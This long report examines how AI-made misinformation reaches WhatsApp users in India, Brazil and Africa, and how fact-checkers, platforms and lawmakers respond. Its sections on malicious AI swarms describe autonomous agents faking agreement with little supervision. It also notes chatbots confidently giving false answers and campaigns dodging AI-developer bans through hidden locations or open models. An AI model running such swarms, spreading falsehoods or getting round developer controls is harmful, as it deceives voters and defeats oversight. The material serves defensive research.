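In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began testing chatbots by asking them about false claims just before it published its own articles on them. In five months it found 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini. Most of the models it tested wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged aeroplane window as real. Full Fact didn't report how many questions it had asked, so we can't work out an error rate.

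Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said Google's own website debunked the same claims correctly. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had not tested the ordinary version of ChatGPT and had given it links to posts instead of the pictures. A WhatsApp user would usually have the picture, though the free chatbot on her phone may not use the company's best model.

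Several models switched to correct answers after Full Fact published its articles, sometimes citing them. Chatbots that search the web therefore depend partly on the fact-checkers they might replace. These chatbots are least reliable when a rumour is new, and tiplines don't have an answer ready then either.

Other tests, like the one ITS Rio ran in Brazil, give percentages, but for different tasks. Two more are:

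| Test | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, ten AI tools | August 2025 | Repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier |
| European Broadcasting Union, four AI assistants | 2025 | At least one significant problem in 45% of answers about the news |

The first row comes from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* describes the second test, in which journalists from 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. A "significant problem" could be a poor source or missing context, so 45% is not the share of answers that were false. Both tests are about a year old or older and used models that companies have since replaced.

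AI can check claims fairly well under good conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the claims in their 2025 persuasion experiments. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. But those were written claims in English about British politics, which are much easier to check than a blurry video with a caption in Hausa.

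None of these tests gives an error rate for Hindi, Swahili or Hausa. AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* reports on a test of chatbots in French and Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language, about the country's November 2024 elections. ChatGPT-4o and Claude did relatively well, while Copilot and Gemini often gave vague or outdated answers. Some chatbots gave wrong answers very confidently, and none had up-to-date information on recent political events. Newer models with web search may do better if someone has published the answer where the search can find it.

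Full Fact's list suggests that language can lead AI tools to make mistakes even in Britain. Grok and a Gemini model mistook a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election victory celebration. Grok also mistook a video of a Gujarati community event for a city council meeting. A speaker of the relevant language could probably have corrected each mistake quickly.

### Seeking people out and waiting for questions

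Persuading and checking take much the same abilities. A chatbot needs to find relevant facts quickly, answer objections and stay patient, whether it is talking someone into a conspiracy theory or out of one. Persuading is easier in one respect, because false claims seem to work as well as true ones. But if a checker wrongly tells a user that a rumour is true, she may repeat it to her family with more confidence.

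The larger difference is who starts the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. A campaign can choose whom to contact, on which subject and how close to the election. A checker usually has to wait for someone to doubt a message and think to ask about it. Few people wrote to the tiplines in Brazil or to DUBAWA's chatbot in Nigeria.

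Fact-checking organisations don't have to wait for people to contact them. In the Brazilian trial, the researchers planned to approach people who already distrusted elections, much as a campaign would approach undecided voters. A fact-checking organisation could do the same with people who had agreed to hear from it, as far as WhatsApp's terms for chatbots allow. But some of them might think the checker was part of a campaign, which could make it less effective. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

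## Whether social checking keeps up as AI persuasion gets cheaper

AI makes false messages cheaper to produce, but relatives still have limited time to check them, and fact-checkers have limited staff. Two simple models show where these limits could matter most. Their inputs are illustrative, because researchers have not measured most of them.

### A model of correction in a group

Suppose a false message reaches n people in a group. Each of them doubts it with probability d, and anyone who doubts it says so with probability s. A particular member then corrects the message with probability ds. If members act independently, the chance that nobody corrects it is (1 − ds)^n, so the chance that at least one person does is:

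1 − (1 − ds)^n

The results for a group of 30 and for a private message are as follows:

| Situation | n | d | s | Chance of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 30 | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Members are half as likely to doubt | 30 | 5% | 20% | 26% |
| Doubters are also half as willing to speak | 30 | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Message to one person | 1 | 10% | 20% | 2% |

A correction also has to persuade people. In Altay and colleagues' experiment, a comment with a link lowered Indians' average belief in false posts by about 11%. If 45% of groups saw a correction that worked this well, average belief across the groups would fall by about 5%. If AI halved the chance of doubt, the drop would be about 3%. Both figures are optimistic, because some members will have read and forwarded the message before anyone objects.

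d and s only appear multiplied together, so people who became half as likely to doubt could make up for it by becoming twice as willing to speak up. That increase in willingness may be hard to achieve. The pupils in Bihar got better at recognising false claims, but on average they were no more willing to tell a friend that a story was false.

The formula overstates the chance of a correction when doubters are concentrated in a few groups. If everybody in one of ten 30-person groups doubts the message and nobody in the other nine does, the average chance of doubting is still 10%, but only the group that already doubts the message is likely to see a correction. If members of half the groups have a 20% chance of doubting and members of the other half have none, about 35% of the groups would see a correction, instead of 45%.

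*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of risks in Africa, cites research showing that information online spreads disproportionately between like-minded people. A party supporter who receives a rumour about a rival candidate will probably forward it to other supporters, who are the least likely to doubt it.

### A model of a tipline

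Suppose a tipline receives 1,000 checkable messages a day. Software matches 80% of them to existing fact-checks and staff can research another 50, so 85% get an answer. If AI-made variants cut the matching rate to 40%, only 45% get an answer with the same staff capacity. To get back to 85%, the staff would have to research 450 messages a day, nine times as many as before.

The assumption of 50 new fact-checks a day is generous, since BOOM published 1,067 in 2025, or about three a day. At three a day, about 80% of people would get an answer before the drop in matching and 40% after it. The share of people who get an answer therefore depends mostly on the matching rate, and hiring a few more fact-checkers would barely change that share.

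The true workload would also be larger. In Shahi and Hale's sample, about two-thirds of messages were out of scope or lacked enough information to check. A tipline with the same mix would receive almost 3,000 messages for every 1,000 checkable ones.

However, the model counts each unmatched message as a separate claim, although one fact-check can answer every copy of a new rumour. If the 600 unmatched messages were 12 copies each of 50 rumours, 50 fact-checks would eventually answer them all. This works only if the software can group the copies. If it fails to match AI variants with old fact-checks, it may also fail to match them with each other.

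### Why the defences might hold

More convincing fakes may make little difference if people judge a message mainly by its source, as Simon and Altay argue. Evidence from Sudan partly supports this. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed popular comments under a March 2024 X post containing a cloned recording in which the head of Sudan's army seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% trusted it. Of the reasons given for distrust, 37% were about the person who had posted the recording and only 10% were about AI.

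People who reject a recording because they distrust whoever posted it will reject it however realistic it sounds. But they may also reject genuine recordings for the same reason, and accept fakes from people they like. In about 16% of cases, commenters seemed to accept the fake recording as real and disputed only the caption, sometimes by defending what the general appeared to have said. Mohamed also describes another AI recording, made by members of the public, that people later shared as authentic. Sudan's national television also broadcast it.

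Attention and demand also limit what cheap messages can do. Simon and Altay point out that during an election, voters already receive more messages than they can take in. People who want false stories about their opponents can easily find them, so producing more may not lead anyone to read more. But Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates, and that flooding people with content is more worrying when they don't know whom to trust. Both conditions are probably more common in low-resource settings.

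Past campaigns give the sceptics some support. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about AI-run campaigns but also cite a study of Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter. The study found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. People ran that operation, so the results show how hard it is to reach voters but not what a campaign with far cheaper labour could achieve.

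Fact-checkers can also use AI. In the tipline model, software that raised the matching rate from 80% to 90% would let the tipline answer another 100 people a day, twice as many as the staff answer. Translation software could turn one Hindi fact-check into replies in Telugu, Tamil and Marathi, although someone would still need to check the translations.

These tools help least in languages that AI handles badly. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes how weak language models make it harder both to write convincing propaganda in a language and to detect it. Propagandists can work around this by hiring a local writer or switching to a dominant language such as French. Fact-checkers have less choice because they need to understand whatever language people use to ask for help.

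Limited internet access also restricts how many Africans an AI campaign can reach directly. The paper cites a survey of 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025 in which radio was the most widely used source of news. But journalists, teachers and religious leaders are more likely than most people to be online, and they can pass a false claim on to people who are offline. A fact-check published online may never reach them.

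### Why they might fail

If a campaign can make existing false stories harder to check, for example by rewording them, it doesn't have to create demand for more. Daepp and colleagues think AI is dangerous mainly because it makes campaigns more efficient, including by making content harder to detect and easier to translate, and less because it produces realistic fakes.

Variants of a rumour make checking harder for groups as well as tiplines. If three versions reach the group of 30 and members treat each as a new message, the chance that all three are corrected is only about 9%. In practice, someone who has just corrected the first version may recognise the second, but may also get tired of objecting.

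A campaign that moved from group messages to private chatbot conversations would avoid relatives' corrections altogether, even if its claims were no more convincing.

### Manufactured agreement

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past interactions and work towards a shared goal with little human supervision. Each agent varies what it writes and adapts to how people respond. Older networks of automated accounts often posted the same text at similar times, which made them easier to detect.

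The accounts in a swarm can like each other's posts and repeat a claim in several communities, so that it appears to have wide support. A woman who doubts the claim but sees ten approving replies may decide not to speak up. If this halved doubters' willingness to speak, the chance of a correction in the group of 30 would fall from 45% to 26%, the same as if half of them had stopped doubting.

False agreement can also make it less useful to ask other people. Suppose she asks 25 people whether the rumour is true, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they decided independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If they are all repeating what they read in the same place, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, which is no better than asking one person. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that swarms could destroy this independence, because people would mistake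 many coordinated accounts for many separate opinions.

AI accounts could use the same methods to spread false corrections and to attack people who make honest ones. According to the paper, people may also falsely accuse real users of being bots. A member who objects to a rumour in a public group might struggle to prove that she is a person, though her family would know.

AI accounts would also struggle to join a family group unnoticed. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect distrust of public platforms to push more people into private groups, which can have better norms and more context but may expose members to fewer opposing views. In the model, this shift would mean fewer false accounts but also fewer people inclined to doubt.

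*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* reports no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and predicts that people and AI will work together first. For example, AI could write many versions of a message, and local activists or influencers could choose which ones to post under their own names. If a cousin forwards one of these posts, checking whether the accounts are human won't reveal the campaign, because the activist and the cousin are both real people.

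### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also give people an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarises US experiments in which politicians responded to true stories about their own scandals. Those who falsely called the story fake news kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing, but the tactic worked less well when there was video evidence. *cry fake news and gain support*, another summary of the research, reports that fact-checking can eliminate this advantage.

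A later experiment did find that a politician can benefit from calling a genuine video fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of a US politician slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or said the video was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale after the deepfake claim than after the apology, and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

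The comparison may overstate how well the lie works. An apology admits the offence, so part of the gap could come from the damage done by apologising. No group saw a politician who stayed silent. Only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings was statistically linked to greater suspicion of the video. Most participants were students, and they were judging politicians from another country.

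In Sudan, a false claim of this kind mostly failed. After a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol leaked in 2023, he said AI had produced it. Mohamed found that 91% of 105 popular comments expressed distrust of his statement and only 2% believed it. Many commenters argued that AI could not have imitated the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. That argument gets weaker as voice cloning improves. Others considered Ardol dishonest, a judgement that doesn't depend on technology.

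A niece who plays her uncle a genuine recording may therefore need other evidence that the event happened, such as an eyewitness account or a fact-check from an organisation he trusts.

### Calls from a familiar voice

A scammer who clones a relative's voice only has to fool the victim until the money is gone. The victim can defend herself by hanging up and calling the relative on a number she already has. This doesn't become less effective as fakes improve, because the call goes to the relative's own phone and she doesn't have to judge whether the first voice was real.

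Brazilian authorities recommend this approach. In a leaflet, the federal police (Polícia Federal) tell people to doubt even audio and video of someone they know, and to confirm a request through an official or familiar contact. CERT.br, the country's computer security response team, gives its advice under the heading "confirm first, transfer later".

Scammers can fake the number shown on an incoming call, so it is not a safe substitute. In *Users really do answer telephone scams* (2019), a field test of phone scams, faking the caller ID significantly helped to trick people into revealing their US social security number. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested a faked number together with a cloned voice on seven pairs of relatives or friends and found the combination highly persuasive.

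Calling back can still fail if the relative's phone is off, the victim has no phone credit, or a thief has taken over the relative's number or WhatsApp account. Families can agree on a code word for these cases. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw this as the only immediate defence. An older adult quoted in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) suggested asking a question about the family that a scammer couldn't answer.

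The harder problem is getting people to call before they pay. Many of the 37 older adults in that study said they already contacted relatives to check suspicious information, but they first had to notice that something was suspicious. In one experiment in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners judged cloned voices to be human 70% of the time and real voices 72% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used scam scripts, found that the signs people rely on to recognise a human voice are outdated for modern voice software.

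In two Indian cases from 2026, victims exposed a scam by contacting the real person, but only after they had paid. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who heard what sounded like an acquaintance asking for money for a hospital emergency. He transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, then contacted the real acquaintance. In Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Cyber Fraud* (2026), a security guard made three transfers, totalling 35,000 rupees, before contacting the friend whose voice the scammer had apparently cloned. People who call first lose nothing and seldom appear in the news, so such cases can't show how often checking this way works.

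A family rule of always calling back before sending money would protect people better than calling back only when they are suspicious. Suppose 100 people get a call from a cloned voice, and only those who become suspicious call back. If better clones reduce the number of suspicious people from 40 to 10, then 30 more people are at risk, even though calling back works as well as before. The rule avoids this problem as long as everyone follows it even when the caller says there is no time.

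Surveys do not show how many people follow such a rule. *India Consumer Scam Report 2025* (Falvey and Hackwood, 2025), based on an online survey of about 500 adults for the mobile industry body GSMA, reports that a growing share of people call back on official numbers after a scam, but gives no percentage. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams*, 93% of adults said they took at least one step to check whether an offer was legitimate. For 27%, the steps included looking for spelling and grammar mistakes, which does not help with a phone call. In a UK bank's survey reported by CNN (2024), 8% of people said they would send money to a friend or relative even if the call seemed strange.

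It is also unclear how common cloned-voice scams are. In Falvey and Hackwood's survey, 10% of Indians believed an AI-enabled scam had targeted them. In the UK bank's survey, more than a quarter of people said they had been the target of a voice-cloning scam in the past year. These figures may be inaccurate, because people who can't reliably recognise a cloned voice may miss some scams and mistake ordinary impostors for AI. India recorded about 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025, but Seth notes that the government has no separate figure for voice cloning.

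### Measurements that would decide the dispute

Researchers could test much of the disagreement by measuring the inputs to the two models. To find out whether AI reduces doubt, they could show people the same false claim in AI-written and human-written messages, under the name of a relative or a stranger, and repeat the test as AI improves. Simon and Altay's case would be stronger if the sender's name mattered much more than whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and if doubt stayed stable from year to year.

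Tiplines could publish the share of messages they match to existing fact-checks each month in each language. Staff would also need to examine a sample of the unmatched messages, because the share could fall just because there was more news. If a growing proportion of the unmatched messages were rewordings of claims that fact-checkers had already answered, the software would be failing to keep up with the variants. Researchers could get an earlier warning by asking AI to rewrite several hundred checked claims in Hindi, Portuguese and Hausa and counting how many the software still matched.

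To study manufactured agreement, researchers could put consenting participants in mock group chats where zero, three or ten accounts endorse a rumour. They would need to record both what participants believed and whether those who doubted the rumour said so. They could then use donated chats from real groups to measure how often members correct false messages and how often they wrongly "correct" true ones. An experiment on the liar's dividend in India or Brazil could compare the effects of falsely calling real evidence AI-generated, staying silent and apologising. It could also test whether a relative or a fact-checker can undo the effect of the false claim.

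For cloned voices, the most useful figure would be the share of people who call back before paying. Banks and police could ask everyone who reports an attempted scam, including those who lost no money, whether and when they contacted the real person. Many people who avoid a scam never report it, so researchers would also need to make simulated scam calls to volunteers who had agreed to receive one at some point in the following months. They could vary the quality of the clones to test whether people with a fixed rule of calling back still do so when the voice is convincing.

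## What platforms, AI developers and lawmakers have done

### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp can slow the spread of a message without reading it. Each forwarded message carries an encrypted counter, which the app uses to limit how many chats a user can forward it to at once. In 2018, after mobs in India killed people over rumours of child kidnappers, WhatsApp cut the limit there to five chats, and in January 2019 it extended this limit to the rest of the world. The limit and a label on forwarded messages were already in place when the Checkpoint tipline opened that spring, according to MobyGeek's *WhatsApp To Add Fact-Checking Service Ahead Of Indian Elections*. Since April 2020, users can forward a message labelled "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time.

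If one reader in every chat forwards a rumour to as many chats as the app allows, a cap of five means the rumour reaches 3,125 new chats in the fifth round (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5). With a cap of 20, which WhatsApp first tried outside India, it would reach 3.2 million. The one-chat limit applies after the fifth round, so with the cap of five, each later round adds another 3,125 chats instead of five times as many as the last. But if two readers in every chat forward the rumour, the number of new chats still doubles each round.

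A few weeks after the 2020 change, WhatsApp announced that the number of "highly forwarded" messages had fallen by 70%. The company did not show how many of those messages were false, or how many people had started copying text into new messages instead of forwarding it. Melo and colleagues (2019) simulated the five-chat cap in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the simulation, the cap considerably delayed the spread of messages but did not stop the most viral ones. A delay could still help a tipline that takes about three days to answer.

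These forwarding limits affect relatives more than campaigns. A user who saves a video and uploads it again resets the count, and a campaign that uses AI to write a new version for each group doesn't need to forward anything.

### Meta's fact-checking programme

Meta pays fact-checkers outside the United States to rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2025, it replaced the US part of this programme with Community Notes, which volunteers write and rate. In August 2026, according to IANS's *US lawmakers slam Meta’s election safeguards* (2026), 19 US lawmakers objected that this had shifted verification to users who may lack the time or expertise for it. WhatsApp has always left verification to its users, who may also lack the time or expertise.

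On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reports that Meta wants the notes to eventually replace fact-checking there, but has set no date and will keep paying fact-checkers during the test. Meta left out Brazil, its largest market in the region, and the test does not cover India or any African country.

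The notes that volunteers write on Meta's platforms seem to cover different claims from those that professionals check. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of them had a note, compared with 20.5% for the equivalent programme on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many US posts a day as it did under the old programme, and that its notes need time to become established. Meta could be labelling more posts even though few of those AFP checked have notes, since volunteers may be annotating many posts that AFP would never have checked.

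Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, has opposed simply replacing fact-checking with Community Notes. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025), which dates the decision to 26 March 2026, warned that notes were not an adequate substitute outside the US and could do harm in polarised countries and during tense elections. In September, the board repeated its advice to keep both systems, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). After Meta announced the Latin American test, AFP's news director, Phil Chetwynd, said volunteers need fact-checked journalism and other good sources for their notes. AFP earns money from Meta's fact-checking programme, but his point also applies to the volunteer checkers in southern African groups, who mostly relied on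 mainstream news.

Fact-checkers' labels and community notes cannot appear on private WhatsApp messages, so Meta's fact-checking programme matters to WhatsApp users mainly because it pays the people who run tiplines. According to Meta, fact-checking organisations in nearly 50 countries, including India and Brazil, answer questions on WhatsApp. The programme provided about a third of the average fact-checking organisation's income worldwide in 2025, but the share could be much higher or lower in India, Brazil or Kenya. In Vera Files' *Global fact checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, Glenn Kessler, a veteran American fact-checker, warns his colleagues against depending on "the whims of one entity".

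Meta can miss false posts even when it is able to read them. Before Brazil's October 2026 election, Amnesty International (2026) submitted 15 advertisements in Portuguese to Facebook to test its moderation of election disinformation. Facebook reviews adverts before they run, but it missed more than half of these. Amnesty stopped them from going live. Fifteen adverts are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they were in a major language and Facebook had time to prepare for the election.

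### WhatsApp's rules on AI chatbots

Tiplines use the WhatsApp Business Platform, which lets an organisation connect its own software to the app. In October 2025, Meta announced terms that would keep other companies' AI assistants off the platform from 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. The terms, quoted in PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*, bar an AI company from using the platform to offer its technology when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary)" function.

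Competition authorities in Brazil and the European Union intervened. The Brazilian case began with complaints from the companies behind two chatbots, Luzia and Zapia. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update* reports that CADE, Brazil's competition authority, ordered Meta on 12 January to suspend the new terms. After CADE's tribunal upheld the order in March, Meta let the chatbots operate but charged their owners $0.0625 per reply.

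In April, CADE's tribunal upheld a fine against Meta and decided that chatbots should operate without additional charges (CADE, 2026). The decision was unanimous, and the fine would keep growing daily until Meta proved that it had fully complied (CADE, *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento*, 2026). Six months later, Meta's published policy still listed a charge for Brazil.

In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission similarly concluded that the fee appeared to have the same practical effect as the ban, and ordered Meta to restore free access. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

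Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) allows general-purpose assistants from other companies only where the law requires it. In mid-October 2026, the position was as follows:

| Where the user is | Other companies' general-purpose assistants |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Allowed, with a charge for each reply |
| EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | Allowed, free since 13 May 2026 |
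| Türkiye | Allowed, free since 15 October 2026 |
| India and all African countries | Not allowed |

Users in India and Africa can still open another company's chatbot in a browser or a separate app. But where a mobile operator exempts WhatsApp from data charges, someone who has run out of data may be able to ask only Meta AI. They would then depend on its accuracy, and in ITS Rio's test before the Brazilian election, Meta AI failed to identify the current year.

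### How the rules affect fact-checkers' bots

An ordinary tipline seems safe from the ban, because people use it to get fact-checks written by journalists and the software that matches questions to those fact-checks is incidental. DUBAWA's Nigerian chatbot is harder to classify. A large language model interprets each question and composes the answer, so Meta could call AI the chatbot's primary function. But the chatbot answers one kind of question from a limited set of sources, and Meta describes the restriction in its pricing policy as one on general-purpose assistants. Because Meta applies the terms, a fact-checker planning such a bot has to rely on Meta's interpretation.

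Fact-checkers also face a new WhatsApp charge, unrelated to AI. Meta let organisations reply to users for free from November 2024, but from 1 October 2026 they get 1,000 free replies a month per phone number and pay for each further one, at a rate that varies by country (Meta, 2026). Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists only two exceptions, the monthly allowance and conversations that start from an advert, and neither is specifically for fact-checkers. Meta could still cover fact-checkers' costs through separate agreements.

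In Brazil, the new charge was about 0.68 US cents per reply at July's prices. During the 2022 election, the three fact-checkers' tiplines that Hale and colleagues studied received 49,422 submissions in eleven weeks. If each submission had led to three automated or human replies, the tiplines would together have paid about $950 after their free allowance. If the fact-checkers had been classified as AI companies, they would have paid roughly $9,000, at the 6.25 US cents per reply that Meta set for such companies in March.

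A few hundred dollars is little compared with a fact-checker's salary. The bigger problem is for tiplines without a bank card on file, because Meta stops delivering their replies after the first 1,000 in a month. A small organisation could reach that limit in the week before an election, and people who wrote in afterwards would get no reply. ICTworks' *Meta wants to charge for WhatsApp messages* raises similar concerns about chatbots that offer advice on health, education and emotional support, where a helpful conversation may take dozens of replies.

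Slow answers cost more because an organisation can reply freely only within 24 hours of the user's last message. After that, it has to use a template, a message in a fixed format, which has no monthly free allowance. The answers in Shahi and Hale's study took about three days on average, so many would have missed the window. A prompt first reply to a user who arrives through an advert can open a free period of up to seven days, so the tiplines could have avoided paying for these answers that way, but they would have had to pay for the advert.

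Ordinary users pay nothing to send WhatsApp messages. A rumour in Nigeria claimed they would be charged, but DUBAWA's *Misleading! WhatsApp not set to charge Nigerians N14 per message* explains that the charges apply to businesses.

### What AI developers forbid and whom they ban

An AI company can see the text its tools generate before anyone sends it into an encrypted WhatsApp chat, where WhatsApp can't read it. If a campaign writes its rumours with ChatGPT, OpenAI may recognise what the user is doing and close the account, but it can't see which groups receive the text or delete it from them.

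OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning, election interference and using someone's face or voice without consent in ways that could mislead people. Anthropic's September 2025 policy allows political discussion but forbids deceptive political content and voter targeting. A developer often has to guess a user's purpose. For example, the influencer in India who used ChatGPT to vary the captions on posts may have made requests that looked much like those of a shopkeeper advertising shoes.

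The operations OpenAI has reported used AI for some ordinary tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators set up a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know who was behind it. They did their research in good faith, and much of what the centre published was their own work.

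The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation but also to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Some of the claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the people behind the accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI found that campaigns that got stories into established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

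A family would find it difficult to check a claim from the research centre. A relative who looked the centre up would find a real organisation with real employees, and nothing in the writing of its genuine research would suggest AI. Asking who wrote an article wouldn't expose the operation either, because the employees would truthfully say they wrote it.

Earlier reports concern India and Africa more directly. Michigan Public (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had disrupted an Israeli operation with some activity aimed at India's elections. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said AI had not solved the main problem for such operations, which was getting their content in front of people in a credible way. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), published in October, described banning accounts of Russian origin that made content for audiences in Africa and the UK. The operators had also tried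 to use other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI had already reported on the operation a year earlier.

A ban therefore delays an operation but doesn't end it. The Russian operators in Latin America reached ChatGPT through software that hid their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer the service in Russia. A campaign can also run an open model on its own computers, where no developer sees the requests. Reports of bans cover only the operations a company caught, so they can't show how many it missed, and they rarely trace messages into private chats.

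### Marks of AI origin

Developers also mark some of what their models produce, mainly in two ways. The first is a signed record attached to the file, stating which tool made it. Several large companies use a shared standard for this, called Content Credentials. The second is an invisible watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, which slightly alters the pixels or sound in a pattern that software can detect.

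The attached record is easy to lose. WhatsApp normally removes it when compressing a picture for sending, and a screenshot removes it too. The record can survive if someone sends the picture as a document, but few people forward a shocking photo that way. An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself, so it is much more likely to survive compression and repeated forwarding, although heavy editing can damage it.

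Even a watermark that survives helps only if somebody checks for it. Since November 2025, people have been able to upload a picture to Google's Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. In a family group, someone would first have to doubt the picture, save it and know where to check. The check can confirm some fakes, but if it finds no watermark, the picture could be genuine or could come from an open model whose user turned off marking.

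Marks work even less well for text. A developer can make a model favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect, but a short caption has too few words to show the pattern reliably, and rewording or translating the caption can erase it.

### India's rules on synthetic content

India introduced a legal duty to label synthetic media through amendments to its information technology rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026. The amendments apply to online intermediaries, including social media platforms and services that people use to make or share AI content. Companies that offer tools for making realistic synthetic media must label the results prominently and, where technically feasible, embed lasting data that identifies their origin. Large social media companies must ask users whether a post is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label synthetic posts.

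The amendments also cut the time companies have to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. Popular rumours often spread within hours, so the shorter deadline can make a difference, but the three hours begin only when the order or notice arrives. They also leave a company little time to check whether a recording is genuine, so an official who wrongly calls one a deepfake might get it taken down.

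Most of this has no effect in an encrypted chat. WhatsApp could ask a user whether her video is synthetic, but couldn't check her answer without reading the message. The duty to ask applies to content that users display, upload or publish, which fits a public post better than a private message. A removal order can apply to a WhatsApp channel, which is not end-to-end encrypted, but the company can't search private chats for copies of a video. A label that the AI tool puts into the picture would still appear in the chat unless someone cropped it out.

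Since 2021, India has required large messaging services to be able to identify the first person in the country to send a particular private message, if a court or the government demands it in connection with certain serious offences. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court, arguing that compliance would require breaking encryption, and its lawyer said in 2024 that the company would leave India if forced to break it. Even if the rule worked as intended, AI rewording would weaken it, since each new version of a rumour has a different first sender.

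### Brazil's election rules and platform liability

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, regulates campaigns as well as platforms. Since 2024, its rules have required campaigns to label AI-made content and banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown consents. A candidate who breaks the ban can be disqualified or lose office. The rules also ban chatbots that pose as a candidate in conversations with voters.

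For the 2026 election, the court added duties for companies that offer AI. Among other things, Resolution 23.755 of 2026 bars platforms' AI systems from ranking or recommending candidates, according to a guide by Meta on the court's website. In tests researchers ran before the election, chatbots from several companies suggested candidates anyway. More than half of the AI-made election posts that Lupa counted during the campaign had no AI label.

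The court's rules on election advertising exempt messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups. The rules therefore don't apply to a son who forwards a deepfake to his family, though they do apply to the campaign that made it. The court also bans mass messaging to people who haven't agreed to it. WhatsApp can help enforce that ban because it already looks for accounts that send messages in bulk.

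Brazil's Supreme Court changed the wider law on platform liability in June 2025. Until then, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it ignored a court order to remove it. Now it can also be liable if it ignores a notice about unlawful content, though defamation claims still require a court order. The court presumes that platforms are liable for illegal content in paid adverts and artificial networks of accounts unless they show that they acted diligently and promptly. This presumption would cover the adverts in Amnesty's test if their content was illegal.

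The judges kept the old rule for private messaging because Brazil's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. WhatsApp is still liable for what people write to each other only if it disobeys a court order. The ruling gives Meta a stronger reason to remove an unlawful video from Facebook, but little reason to change how WhatsApp handles the same video in a family group.

### African laws that bind the sender

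The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, encourages member states to develop their own AI policies and address risks such as disinformation. It doesn't bind companies, and governments can choose how much of it to adopt.

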